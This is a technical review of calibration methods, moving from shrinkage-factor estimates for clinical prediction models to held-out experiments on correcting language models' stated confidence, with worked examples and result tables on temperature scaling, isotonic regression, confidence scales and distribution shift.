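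Statisticians measure whether predictions are too extreme by fitting a logistic regression to the outcomes of new patients, with the predicted log-odds as the only predictor. The slope of this regression, called the calibration slope, is 1 if the predictions have the right spread, below 1 if they are too extreme, and above 1 if they are too close together. For population A, the calibration slope of the raw confidence is 0.47, the same slope fitted by Platt scaling.

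A slope of 1 doesn't establish calibration, because adding the same amount to every patient's log-odds makes all the risks too high without changing the slope. Evaluators therefore also compare the average predicted risk with the observed share of events.

The best S for a model is its calibration slope in the population where doctors will use it. The statistician usually has only the patients used to build the model, and has to estimate S from them. A formula that Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie proposed in 1990, known as the heuristic estimate, is

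S = 1 − Q/LR

LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model with no predictors. Q useless predictors would produce an LR of about Q by chance, so Q/LR is roughly the share of the apparent improvement that chance could explain. With 10 predictors, S is 0.9 when LR is 100 and 0.5 when LR is 20.

The bootstrap estimate takes more computing. The software draws a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It refits the model to this sample and calculates the refitted model's calibration slope on the original patients. It repeats this a few hundred times and uses the average slope as S.

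### How much the estimates vary

In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) simulated 500 data sets at each of ten sizes, from 100 to 1,000 patients. Half the patients had the event. Five of the 20 predictors were related to the event, and the other 15 were noise. They fitted an unshrunk model to each data set, applied both estimates of S, and checked every model on 5,000 new patients.

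They also tested three methods that shrink the coefficients during fitting. Ridge regression penalizes the log-likelihood by subtracting a constant λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The lasso uses their absolute values instead and can set some coefficients to exactly zero. Elastic net combines the two penalties. The software chooses λ by cross-validation. It splits the patients into, say, five parts, fits the model on four, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. Because these methods don't shrink every coefficient by the same factor, they can change the order of the predicted risks.

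At the smallest sample sizes, some methods produced calibration slopes ranging from about 0 to 5. A slope near 0 means that the predictions are almost unrelated to the outcomes. A slope of 5 means that the shrinkage was far too strong, so a patient with a true risk of 80% could get a prediction of 57%. With larger samples, the slopes averaged close to 1 and varied much less, for example from 0.8 to 1.2. The bootstrap estimate of S varied less than the heuristic one when samples were small and the models needed a lot of shrinkage.

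The researchers also showed the problem in data from 262 real patients with hypertension and no other conditions. They built a linear regression to predict blood pressure after one year from seven measurements. The bootstrap gave S = 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With a random sample of 50 of these patients, S was 0.78 and the interval ran from 0.43 to 1.21, so it is unclear from the smaller sample whether to cut the coefficients by more than half or increase them by a fifth.

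This uncertainty affects individual predictions. With all 262 patients, using the lower end of the interval instead of the upper end changed the predicted blood pressure by more than 10 mmHg for seven people. With 50 patients, it changed the prediction by more than 10 mmHg for ten people, including three for whom the change was more than 15 mmHg.

How much S varies also depends on how much of the variance in the outcome the model explains. A model of children's lung capacity explained 81%, compared with 23% for the blood-pressure model, and its S stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1 even with 20 children. But this model needed hardly any shrinkage. Riley and colleagues conclude that shrinkage methods are least reliable when overfitting is worst. They recommend using these methods with samples large enough that S is expected to be at least 0.9.

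### Why the correction can go the wrong way

The error in S is related to the error it is supposed to correct. Earlier simulations found a negative correlation between the estimated and the ideal shrinkage, according to Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021) in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*. Van Calster and colleagues (2020) ran one of these simulations and stated their conclusion in the title, *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*.

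A model with one predictor shows how this can happen. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.5 and the standard error is 0.2. If a sample gives 0.7, the ideal S is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. But the LR is about (0.7/0.2)² = 12.25, so the heuristic gives S = 0.92, which is too little shrinkage. If another sample gives 0.4, the coefficient is already too small and the ideal S is 1.25. The LR is only about 4, so the heuristic gives 0.75 and makes the coefficient smaller still. The sample that exaggerates the effect by chance also has the larger LR, so the heuristic shrinks its coefficient less.

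In a larger study, *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, Pate, Martin and Riley (2026) separated this variability from bias, the error that remains after averaging over many samples. They generated 15,000 scenarios at random, with 250 data sets in each, and kept 14,156 of the scenarios after removing extreme cases. They calculated the ideal S for each model from a simulated population of a million people.

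The heuristic was often biased, and the direction of the bias depended on how well the model could rank patients. When the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.85, the heuristic's average S was too high, by up to 0.39 in the middle 95% of scenarios, so it shrank too little. When the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.65, the average S was too low, by up to 0.58. The direction changed at an AUROC of about 0.73, although the researchers warn that this figure may depend on how they generated the data. The median size of the bias was 0.032 for the heuristic and 0.007 for the bootstrap, which they recommend.

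Their example with real patients is less clear-cut. They drew samples of 100 to 1,000 from 20,413 intensive-care patients and predicted kidney injury with 10 or 20 predictors. In six of the eight combinations of sample size and predictor count, the heuristic's average was closer than the bootstrap's to the slope in the full data. With 10 predictors and 250 patients, for example, the heuristic averaged 0.54 and the bootstrap 0.66, while that slope was 0.56. The AUROC was about 0.70, near the point where the heuristic has little bias. The example therefore doesn't overturn the general result, but it shows that the method that is better overall can be worse for a particular problem.

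The bootstrap can have low bias and still be unreliable for a single sample. Pate and colleagues picked six scenarios in which the average bootstrap estimate was within 0.01 of the average ideal S. Within each scenario, the ideal S varied considerably between data sets, but the bootstrap estimate varied much less, so it couldn't match the ideal in each data set.

### Better on average, worse for some samples

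Riley and other statisticians proposed a minimum sample size in 2019 to limit overfitting:

n = Q / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here S is the target, usually 0.9, and R² is the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how much the predictors explain. Martin and colleagues tested whether shrinkage is still unstable in samples that meet this and two related criteria. They ran eight scenarios with 500 data sets each. The table shows one scenario, in which the sample size was 898, 20% of patients had the event and all ten predictors were related to it.

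| Method | Median calibration slope | Middle 95% of slopes |
|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.91 | 0.77–1.12 |
| Heuristic S | 0.98 | 0.82–1.22 |
| Bootstrap S | 0.98 | 0.83–1.23 |
| Lasso | 1.01 | 0.82–1.30 |
| Ridge | 1.02 | 0.88–1.28 |

Every method brought the median slope closer to 1 but also produced more models whose predictions were too close together. To weigh the two effects, the researchers calculated the root-mean-square distance of the slopes from 1. This distance was consistently smaller with bootstrap S than with no shrinkage. With the lasso and ridge regression, it was usually slightly larger than with no shrinkage or the same.

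A developer with one sample may care more about the chance of getting an acceptable model. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, count a model as acceptable if its slope is between 0.85 and 1.15. They simulated an event that 10% of patients had, with an AUROC of 0.7, and chose sample sizes that gave unshrunk models a median slope of 0.9. The chance of an acceptable unshrunk model was 73% with 12 predictors but 54% with four. Models with fewer predictors need fewer patients to reach the same average slope, and the slope varies more with fewer patients.

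Shrinking with bootstrap S moved the median slope close to 1, but with six predictors it raised the chance of an acceptable model only from 60% to 65%. The benefit was larger for models with more predictors. With ten, an unshrunk model needed 2,460 patients for an 80% chance of an acceptable slope, and a shrunk one needed about 2,000. The researchers still advise calculating the sample size as if the model would not be shrunk, then shrinking it unless it has very few predictors.

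### Making the estimates more stable

Part of the instability comes from how software chooses the penalty, λ. In ten-fold cross-validation, each trial model uses only 90% of the patients. Smaller samples need more shrinkage, so the chosen λ tends to be too large for the full sample. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024), in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, fix this by drawing a sample with replacement that is 10/9 of the original size, so that each trial model uses as many patients as the final one. They repeat the procedure 100 times and choose the λ with the lowest average error. Bootstrap tuning, which fits the trial models on ordinary bootstrap samples and tests them on the original patients, gave almost identical results.

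They tested these methods in simulations with 12 predictors, seven of them noise, and counted a model as well calibrated if its slope was between 0.9 and 1.1. At the recommended size of 900 patients, 46% of unshrunk models met this standard, compared with about 65% for ridge regression and the lasso with the new tuning. Uniform shrinkage with bootstrap S did about as well. With 680 patients, the figures fell to 35% for unshrunk models and 53% for ridge regression and the lasso.

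This is a substantial answer to the earlier criticism because it shows that shrinkage can improve the odds for a single sample as well as the average. But about a third of the shrunk models at the recommended size were still outside the range. The study also found that, with 680 patients, bootstrap S brought the slope closer to 1 in 73% of samples. The other samples tend to be those where the unshrunk slope is already close to 1 or above it, and the developer can't identify them without new outcomes.

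Another approach is to shrink the coefficients by different amounts. van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025), in *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, drew 400 samples of 100 people from a health study of 21,570 people and predicted blood pressure. With a single penalty for all the coefficients, the calibration slopes centred near 1 but varied widely. The penalty also shrank the effect of body mass index too much, because most of the other predictors were weaker.

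Estimating a separate penalty for each coefficient, together with the coefficients themselves, largely avoided this. It improved calibration compared with no shrinkage, but at this sample size its predictions were less accurate than those with a shared penalty. The approach could help a developer who trains a probe on many features of an answer, but not one who has only a single confidence score, because then there is only one coefficient to shrink.

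### Applying the results to language models

None of these studies tested a language model, but a slope is just as hard to estimate from few outcomes when the scores come from one. For Population A, a Platt map has one predictor, the log-odds of the raw confidence, and an R² of about 0.05. With these values, the sample-size formula gives a requirement of only about 180 marked answers. The 95% interval for the slope of 0.47 would still run from about 0.15 to 0.79 with that many answers.

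Suppose the sample estimates the average accuracy correctly but puts the slope at one end of this interval. At the low end, the map gives the top group a score of 0.74, so with a threshold of 0.75 the system escalates every answer, at a cost of 1,000. At the high end, the top group scores 0.85, so the system acts on that group's 500 answers, at a total cost of 900. The minimum sample size limits overfitting on average, but here it isn't enough to settle the escalation decision.

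The simulations can't show how much a language model's confidence needs shrinking. The simulated models are overconfident because they overfit small samples, and the problem fades as the samples grow. A language model's overconfidence can have other causes, which remain however many answers are marked, and the heuristic and bootstrap estimates don't measure them. If a developer applied these estimates to a Platt map fitted on 180 answers from population A, the result would show how much the map had overfitted those answers. The heuristic would give a shrinkage factor of about 0.89, which would reduce the fitted slope from 0.47 to about 0.42.

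The simulated cases are also simpler than real ones. The researchers drew the new patients from the same population as the old ones, generated each patient independently, and knew every outcome without error. In most simulations, the fitted formula had the same form as the one that generated the data, so the right S could correct most of the error. The accuracy of a language model's answers may not follow such a formula.

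Most of the simulated predictors were also normally distributed, which spreads the predicted risks widely. A language model's stated confidence, by contrast, is often high and nearly the same for almost every answer. The slope then depends on the few answers with lower scores, so a developer may need many more marked answers than the clinical sample sizes suggest.

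## Held-out experiments on the confidence of language models

Temperature scaling became a standard correction after Guo and colleagues tested it in 2017 on networks that classified images and documents. Those networks computed a probability for each label in a fixed list. A language model writes its stated confidence as text, often after pages of reasoning, so the early successes don't show that one constant can correct it. Recent tests on language models have given mixed results.

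### One constant or a flexible map

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, by Jiang, Zheng and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, audits answers to olympiad problems and compares temperature scaling with isotonic regression on a large number of held-out labels. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b worked together on each of 4,181 problems. In each round, every copy privately proposed an answer with a confidence from 1 to 100, and the most confident copy then addressed the others. This produced 23,391 candidate answers that software could mark. Of these, 51.8% were correct, and mean confidence was 27 points higher than accuracy (95% interval 25 to 29).

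The researchers divided the problems into two halves with a similar mix of difficulty, keeping each problem's candidates together. Each problem has between five and six candidates on average, and these can share a mistake, so dividing the candidates at random could have put the same wrong answer to the same problem in both the fitting set and the test set. They fitted a map on the first half and applied it to the second, then did the reverse. This procedure, called cross-fitting, gives every candidate an adjusted score from a map fitted without labels from its own problem.

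| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.721 | 0.790 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 4.35 | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.722 | 0.580 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.720 | 0.518 |

A single temperature would have left the AUROC unchanged at 0.721. The AUROC changes slightly because each half has its own map, so a candidate from one half can move up to rank above a candidate from the other.

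Temperature scaling halved the ECE, but its Brier score is less impressive. Giving every candidate a score of 0.518 would produce a Brier score of 0.250, which is better than that of the raw scores and only slightly worse than that of the temperature-scaled scores. Isotonic regression's 0.208 is roughly the lowest Brier score that an order-preserving map could reach here, so temperature scaling achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement.

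A single temperature wasn't enough because temperature scaling can only pull scores toward 0.5, and many candidates needed scores well below that. The audit's results at a threshold of 0.7 imply that candidates with stated confidence below 0.7 were right only about 30% of the time. With T = 4.35, a stated 60% becomes 52%, and no temperature could take it below 50%. The correction was too strong for the highest-scoring 14% of candidates, which were right 91% of the time, because it turns even a stated 99% into 74%. A lower temperature would have suited these candidates better but worsened the overconfidence at lower scores. Platt scaling can shift scores as well as stretch them, so it might have closed much of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the researchers didn't test it.

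The same limit seems to matter even more when a system is usually wrong. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested agents that solve a task in several steps by writing and running code. One raw confidence score was the average token probability in the last step. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.101 to 0.071 on SimpleQA, which has factual questions, and from 0.424 to 0.139 on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard expert questions, the ECE fell only from 0.686 to 0.436. If an agent is right 10% of the time and every score is above 0.5, no temperature can bring the ECE below 0.40, because temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it.

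The researchers' own method is a logistic regression on up to 48 features of the whole run, such as how token probabilities change from step to step. On Humanity's Last Exam, its better version had an ECE of 0.031 and an AUROC of 0.644, compared with an AUROC of 0.628 for the temperature-scaled score. The large gain in calibration came with almost no gain in ranking. The regression has an intercept, so it can learn that most attempts fail, which temperature scaling can't do.

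The labels limit how precisely these figures can be read. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers and agreed with human experts in 90–95% of the cases the researchers checked. The 5–10% rate of disagreement is larger than an ECE of 0.031.

### Why part of the gain in ECE is mechanical

Jiang and colleagues emphasize the Brier score over the ECE of 0.008, which they call "partly mechanical". They don't elaborate, but isotonic regression sets scores to the shares of right answers in the fitting half, and ECE compares those scores with the shares in the test half. When the two halves contain similar problems, as they do here, the shares will be close and ECE will be low, whether or not the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

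Combining the two halves can also hide errors. Suppose candidates with a certain stated confidence are right 67% of the time in the first half and 63% in the second, by chance. Each half gets its scores from the other, so the first half's candidates score 0.63 and the second half's 0.67. Both scores are 4 points off. But they fall in the same bin, from 0.6 to 0.7, where the average score and accuracy are both 0.65, so the measured error is zero. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because squared errors can't cancel.

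Bins that hold equal numbers of answers are narrower where scores are crowded, and may separate the 0.63s from the 0.67s. With such bins, the isotonic scores have an ECE between 0.028 and 0.047, depending on the number of bins, while the raw ECE is between 0.272 and 0.279 under every binning scheme the researchers tried. The true calibration error after isotonic regression could therefore be a few percentage points. That is still a large improvement, and the Brier score, which doesn't depend on bins, also fell.

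Labeling errors could also go unnoticed. When numeric and symbolic checks could not settle whether two answers were equivalent, gpt-oss-120b judged them. Two Gemma models rechecked 4,379 of its harder comparisons and agreed with it on 91% and 87% of those they could decide, but these comparisons were between an agent's private answer and its later public one, not between an answer and the reference solution. If the judge consistently accepted one kind of wrong answer, isotonic regression would learn that error from one half of the data and repeat it in the other, and the ECE would stay low.

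### Calibrated scores that barely rank answers

The audit repeats the comparison with a second model, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, and a second set of questions, the multiple-choice biology benchmark LAB-Bench. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic map for each combination of model and question set, again cross-fitting by problem.

| | gpt-oss, mathematics | gpt-oss, biology | Gemma, biology | Gemma, mathematics |
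|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,391 | 2,912 | 4,852 | 14,129 |
| Accuracy | 0.518 | 0.593 | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.790 | 0.729 | 0.879 | 0.839 |
| Raw ECE | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.438 | 0.443 |
| ECE after isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Raw AUROC | 0.721 | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.440 |
| AUROC after isotonic regression | 0.720 | 0.630 | 0.540 | 0.530 |

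The ECE falls to 0.023 or less in all four cases, and it is lowest, at 0.001, for the scores that had the worst ranking at the start. Gemma's raw AUROC on mathematics is below 0.5, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. Isotonic regression can't reverse that tendency, so it merges the scores wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises.

This seems to have happened to most of Gemma's scores. After the fit, their mean was about 0.49, the same as the accuracy, and their Brier score was about 0.246, compared with 0.250 for a constant score of 0.491. The fitted scores are therefore close to that constant, which is uninformative but also has an ECE of zero. With the escalation threshold of 0.75 from the earlier examples, nearly every answer would go to review.

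Merging all the scores into one value would by itself have raised the AUROC from 0.440 to 0.5, so the rise to 0.530 doesn't show that the map separated right answers from wrong ones. The remaining 0.030 can come from parts of the range where the scores were already in the right order, or from differences between the maps for the two halves.

Gemma's mathematics scores also show why correcting the average confidence isn't enough. Mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.348, but the ECE is 0.443, so some groups must have been underconfident. Lowering all the scores would have made those groups more underconfident.

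The researchers also compared two ways of choosing among the answers in a round. For Gemma on mathematics, the answer with the highest raw confidence was right 36.2% of the time, while a valid answer chosen at random was right 47.4% of the time. On biology the figures were 39.9% and 45.5%. The researchers don't give confidence intervals for the separate cases, but the 11-point gap on mathematics would be hard to explain by rounding or a minor labelling problem.

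Better ranking requires other information. For gpt-oss on mathematics, the researchers trained a logistic regression on information available when the copies proposed their answers, and its AUROC was 0.806. The most useful input was the round number, which helped to distinguish candidates from different rounds but not to choose among answers in the same round. Within a round, the regression picked a right answer 49.9% of the time, compared with 49.7% for raw confidence.

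### How the requested scale changes the scores

Before applying any map, a developer can change the scores by asking for them on a different scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an integer confidence on various scales. They always told each model that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty, and they converted each reply to a number between 0 and 1. The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

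On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78–92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 answered 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Gemini's answers of 100 contributed about 0.14 (0.684 × 0.21) of its total ECE of 0.15.

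No map or threshold can separate the 68% of Gemini's answers that share a score of 100, so the system has to act on all of them or escalate all of them. This concentration of scores also makes temperature scaling sensitive to where the software clips scores. If it clips 100% to 0.999, a temperature of about 5.2 brings the score down to the observed 0.79. If it clips to 0.99, the required temperature is about 3.5. Answers at 100% end up the same either way, but an answer at 95% becomes 0.64 in the first case and 0.70 in the second.

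The table gives the raw ECE on four of the scales that Dai and Wang tested, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
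| Qwen3-30B | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Every model did best on the scale from 0 to 20, although its accuracy varied by less than one percentage point among the scales that start at 0. The researchers recommend this scale mainly because it also improved meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-5.2, meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92 (95% interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.14).

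The evidence for better calibration is weaker because it depends on the bins. On MMLU with ten bins of equal width, changing the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 reduced GPT-5.2's ECE from 0.082 to 0.054. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, the ECE fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Llama 4 Maverick's improvement also shrank to 0.003. In addition, every model's ECEs on the three question sets average slightly more than the reported figure. The discrepancy is largest for Qwen3-30B, at 0.187 against a reported 0.17, so differences of one or two hundredths in the table mean little.

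The result for 60–100 is harder to explain away. Converting a reply on this scale to a probability is a linear map. A reply of 90 counts as 0.90 on the 0–100 scale but as (90 − 60)/40 = 0.75 on the 60–100 scale. If a model kept giving the same numbers, its converted scores would be lower and more spread out. But the replies bunched together even more. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's replies covered about 12 points on the original scale and about 3 on the new one, and its meta-d′ fell to 1.38. Some models also ignored unusual limits. When the researchers asked for a number from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies were well outside the range. A reply of 50 would convert to 1.34, which is too high to be a probability.

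Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, reached a different conclusion about the scale. They asked GPT-4o mini for its confidence on 14,267 factual questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. They tried four formats, including 0–20 because of the earlier claim that it helps.

| Format | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
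| 0% to 100% | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Zong and colleagues describe the confidence as robust to format, which is generous because all four formats were about equally bad. At least for GPT-4o mini, the 0–20 scale had no advantage in ECE over 0–100. This doesn't directly contradict Dai and Wang's results. They didn't test GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on about 62% of the PopQA questions. Zong and colleagues also didn't measure meta-d′, and a scale could improve the ranking a little while the average confidence stayed far too high.

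Other parts of the prompt can matter more than the scale. In their main experiments, Zong and colleagues told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, and added five principles about honesty and evidence. They also asked for a best guess after each "I don't know" to measure calibration on every question. Replacing a prompt that only asked for confidence with this one lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.389 to 0.332 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 0.533 to 0.446 for Llama 3 8B. These changes are larger than the differences among the four formats, although both models remained badly overconfident. A developer who fits a calibration map and then changes the prompt this way would be applying the map to scores with a different meaning.

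### Calibration figures for recent models

Published calibration errors for recent models range from under 10 percentage points to more than 50. The table, ordered by accuracy, gives figures for stated confidence before any map is applied.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.08 | Dai and Wang |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA | 0.78 | 0.15 | Dai and Wang |
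| Qwen3-30B | MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA | 0.68 | 0.17 | Dai and Wang |
| gpt-oss-120b | LAB-Bench biology | 0.59 | 0.17 | *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | PopQA | 0.56 | 0.39 | Zong and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | Olympiad mathematics | 0.52 | 0.28 | *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* |
| Gemma 4 31B | LAB-Bench biology | 0.49 | 0.44 | *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* |
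| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 0.10 | 0.51 | Khaitan and colleagues |

The error mostly grows as accuracy falls, because stated confidence changes much less than accuracy does. Differences in error between models tested on different question sets therefore reflect the questions as much as the models. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, the newest model in the table, has the largest error, but its ECE of 0.51 on open conjectures doesn't show that it would be worse calibrated than GPT-5.2 on school mathematics.

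Although Dai and Wang's models answered the same questions, their errors differ too much for a single fixed map to correct. GPT-5.2 most often gave a confidence of 95, and those answers were right 85% of the time. Qwen3-30B most often gave 100, and those answers were right 71% of the time. Linear shrinkage toward 0.5 with k = 0.6 would turn these scores into 0.77 and 0.80. The first would be 8 points too low and the second 9 points too high, and the less accurate answers would still have the higher score.

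## What happens when a map is carried to other tasks, models or forecasters

A fitted map records how often answers at each raw score were right in the source, the population the labels came from. Developers usually want to use the map on a different population, the target, such as next month's questions, a harder subject or a newer model. Whether it still works there depends on what differs between the two populations.

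### Two ways a population can change

A map stays calibrated if only the distribution of scores changes. For example, if the share of answers scoring 0.60 rose from 20% to 60%, but answers at each score were correct as often as in population A, a map fitted on A would still be calibrated.

Covariate shift means that the mix of questions changes while the chance of a right answer to each kind of question stays the same. This can change the accuracy at a given score, because one score often covers several kinds of question. Suppose half the answers at each score in population A are to easy questions and half to hard ones, and the easy ones are right 20 points more often. At 0.95, for example, the easy answers are right 90% of the time and the hard ones 70%, so the map turns 0.95 into 0.80. If the next batch contains only hard questions with the same raw scores, every score from the map is 10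 points too high.

When only the base rate changes, the overall share of right answers changes, but the spread of scores stays the same among right answers and among wrong ones. The odds of being right at every score are then multiplied by the same number, the new overall odds divided by the old. If population A's accuracy falls from 70.5% to 50%, the overall odds fall from 2.39 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2.39, or 0.418. At a score of 0.95, the odds of being right fall from 4 to 1.67, and the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.63.

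The table shows the results of applying the isotonic map fitted on A to both changed populations, with the usual threshold of 0.75, error cost of 4 and review cost of 1.

| Raw score | Score after the map | Accuracy in A | Accuracy, hard questions only | Accuracy, base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
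| ECE after the map | | 0 | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| Cost per 1,000 answers | | 900 | 1,100 | 1,225 |

In both new populations, the system still acts on the top group, although sending every answer to review would cost only 1,000.

A changed base rate is the easier problem to fix. Multiplying the odds by 0.418 is the same as subtracting 0.87 from the log-odds, so a developer with a Platt map can keep the slope and lower the intercept. The developer may not need new labels. In population A, 56.7% of right answers and 33.9% of wrong ones have a raw score of 0.95. If 45.3% of the new answers have that score, the only base rate that fits is 50%.

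But this calculation is valid only if the change was in the base rate. In the batch of hard questions, 50% of answers still score 0.95, so the same calculation gives an accuracy of 70.5%, but the true accuracy is 60.5%. A developer who relies on the scores can't tell from them which kind of change has happened, and has to assume one.

### Difficulty tiers and the pooled map

The olympiad problems in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* come in ten difficulty tiers, and the ECE of gpt-oss-120b's raw confidence is much higher on the harder tiers.

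| Tier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ECE | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.35 |

Tiers 3 and 10 contain few problems, so their figures are less reliable.

The isotonic regression that reduced the overall ECE to 0.008 pooled all ten tiers, and the researchers gave both halves of the data a similar mix of tiers, so the figure applies to that mix. Suppose each tier's average gap also holds for answers with a stated confidence of 0.80. About 67% of those answers would be right in tier 2 and 39% in tier 9. A single map has to give them all the same score. With equal numbers from the two tiers, that score would be 0.53, which is 14 points too low for tier 2 and 14 too high for tier 9. These errors cancel in the pooled ECE, but they would no longer cancel if users sent mostly tier 9 problems.

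Here, a map for hard problems needs a different slope as well as a lower intercept. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of being right rose much more slowly with confidence as problems got harder (the interaction between confidence and difficulty was −1.99, with a 95% interval from −2.30 to −1.68). High confidence is therefore weaker evidence of a right answer on a hard problem than on an easy one. If only the base rate differed between tiers, the slope would be the same in every tier and changing the intercept would be enough.

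Fitting a separate map for each tier would solve this, but the software would need the tier of each new question, and the developer would need enough labeled examples in every tier. A tier label may also mean something different for new problems. The researchers point out that some of these competition problems may have been in the model's training data. If that data included more of the easy ones, confidence could be less accurate on new easy problems than it is in the table.

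### Moving a map without labels from the new task

Dey and colleagues measured how well a map works when the task changes, using two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They computed raw confidence from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. They changed the difficulty (from levels 1–2 to level 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems), the task (from GSM8K to MATH) and the subject (from general knowledge and history to science). They used eight answers to each question, and had labels for 500 source questions but none for the 500 target questions used for adaptation.

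They compared ordinary isotonic regression on the source labels with their own method, which fits an isotonic map to a probe's predictions on the unlabelled target answers. The table gives the mean squared error on separate target questions for two of the three changes. For the change of subject, the outcomes are automated grades from 0 to 1 instead of right-or-wrong labels.

| Change | Model | No map | Map from source labels | Map from probe predictions | Map from 250 labelled target questions | Probe's own score |
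|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Llama | 0.247 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.219 | 0.200 |
| Task | Qwen | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.160 | 0.148 |
| Subject | Llama | 0.325 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| Subject | Qwen | 0.253 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.074 |

Qwen's scores on MATH were worse with the map fitted on GSM8K than with no map. When the subject changed, a map fitted on the wrong population still removed more than half the error, because the raw scores were so poor. A developer who has labels only for the source data can't tell in advance whether a map will help or hurt.

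Across all six combinations of model and change, the map fitted to probe predictions had an average error 4.9% to 16.4% lower than the map fitted to source labels. Much of this gain comes from fitting on the target questions. A map fitted to the same probe's predictions on source questions did worse in all 18 comparisons, and when the source and target were the same set of questions, fitting to probe predictions and fitting to labels gave almost the same error. The probe's own scores did better than the map fitted to its predictions, but using them requires running the probe on every answer.

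The method replaces target labels with the assumption that the probe's errors on the target answers cancel at each raw score. The researchers prove that the map's squared error exceeds that of the best order-preserving map by at most

(b + √u)²

where b is the root-mean-square of the probe's average error at each score, and u is the error from fitting the map to a limited number of answers. More unlabelled answers reduce u but not b. Under covariate shift there is some reason to expect a small b, since the relation between an answer's features and its chance of being right hasn't changed. But a probe trained on school arithmetic may not have learned that relation for competition algebra.

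An older approach, importance weighting, gives more weight to source answers that resemble target answers. It assumes that the source contains enough such answers. When the task or subject changed, a classifier could distinguish source questions from target questions almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Weighting then reduced the effective sample size of the 500 labelled source questions to only about 8 to 46, compared with about 200 for the milder change of difficulty.

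Dey and colleagues also report cases where the probe-based method fails or gains nothing. In a second MATH experiment, they started from a scorer trained on GSM8K and refitted the map on 777 unlabelled level-3 problems. For Llama, this lowered the squared error by 0.006 overall but raised it by 0.005 on Prealgebra, possibly because the same map is used for every subject. For Qwen, the refitted map was slightly worse than one based on source labels.

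Adding source labels can also increase error on the target task. With a linear probe, doubling the labelled GSM8K questions from 500 to 1,000 raised Llama's error on MATH from 0.235 to 0.249, slightly above the 0.247 with no map. The tree-based probe used for the main results stayed at about 0.22. Without labelled MATH questions, a user would have had to guess which probe would do better.

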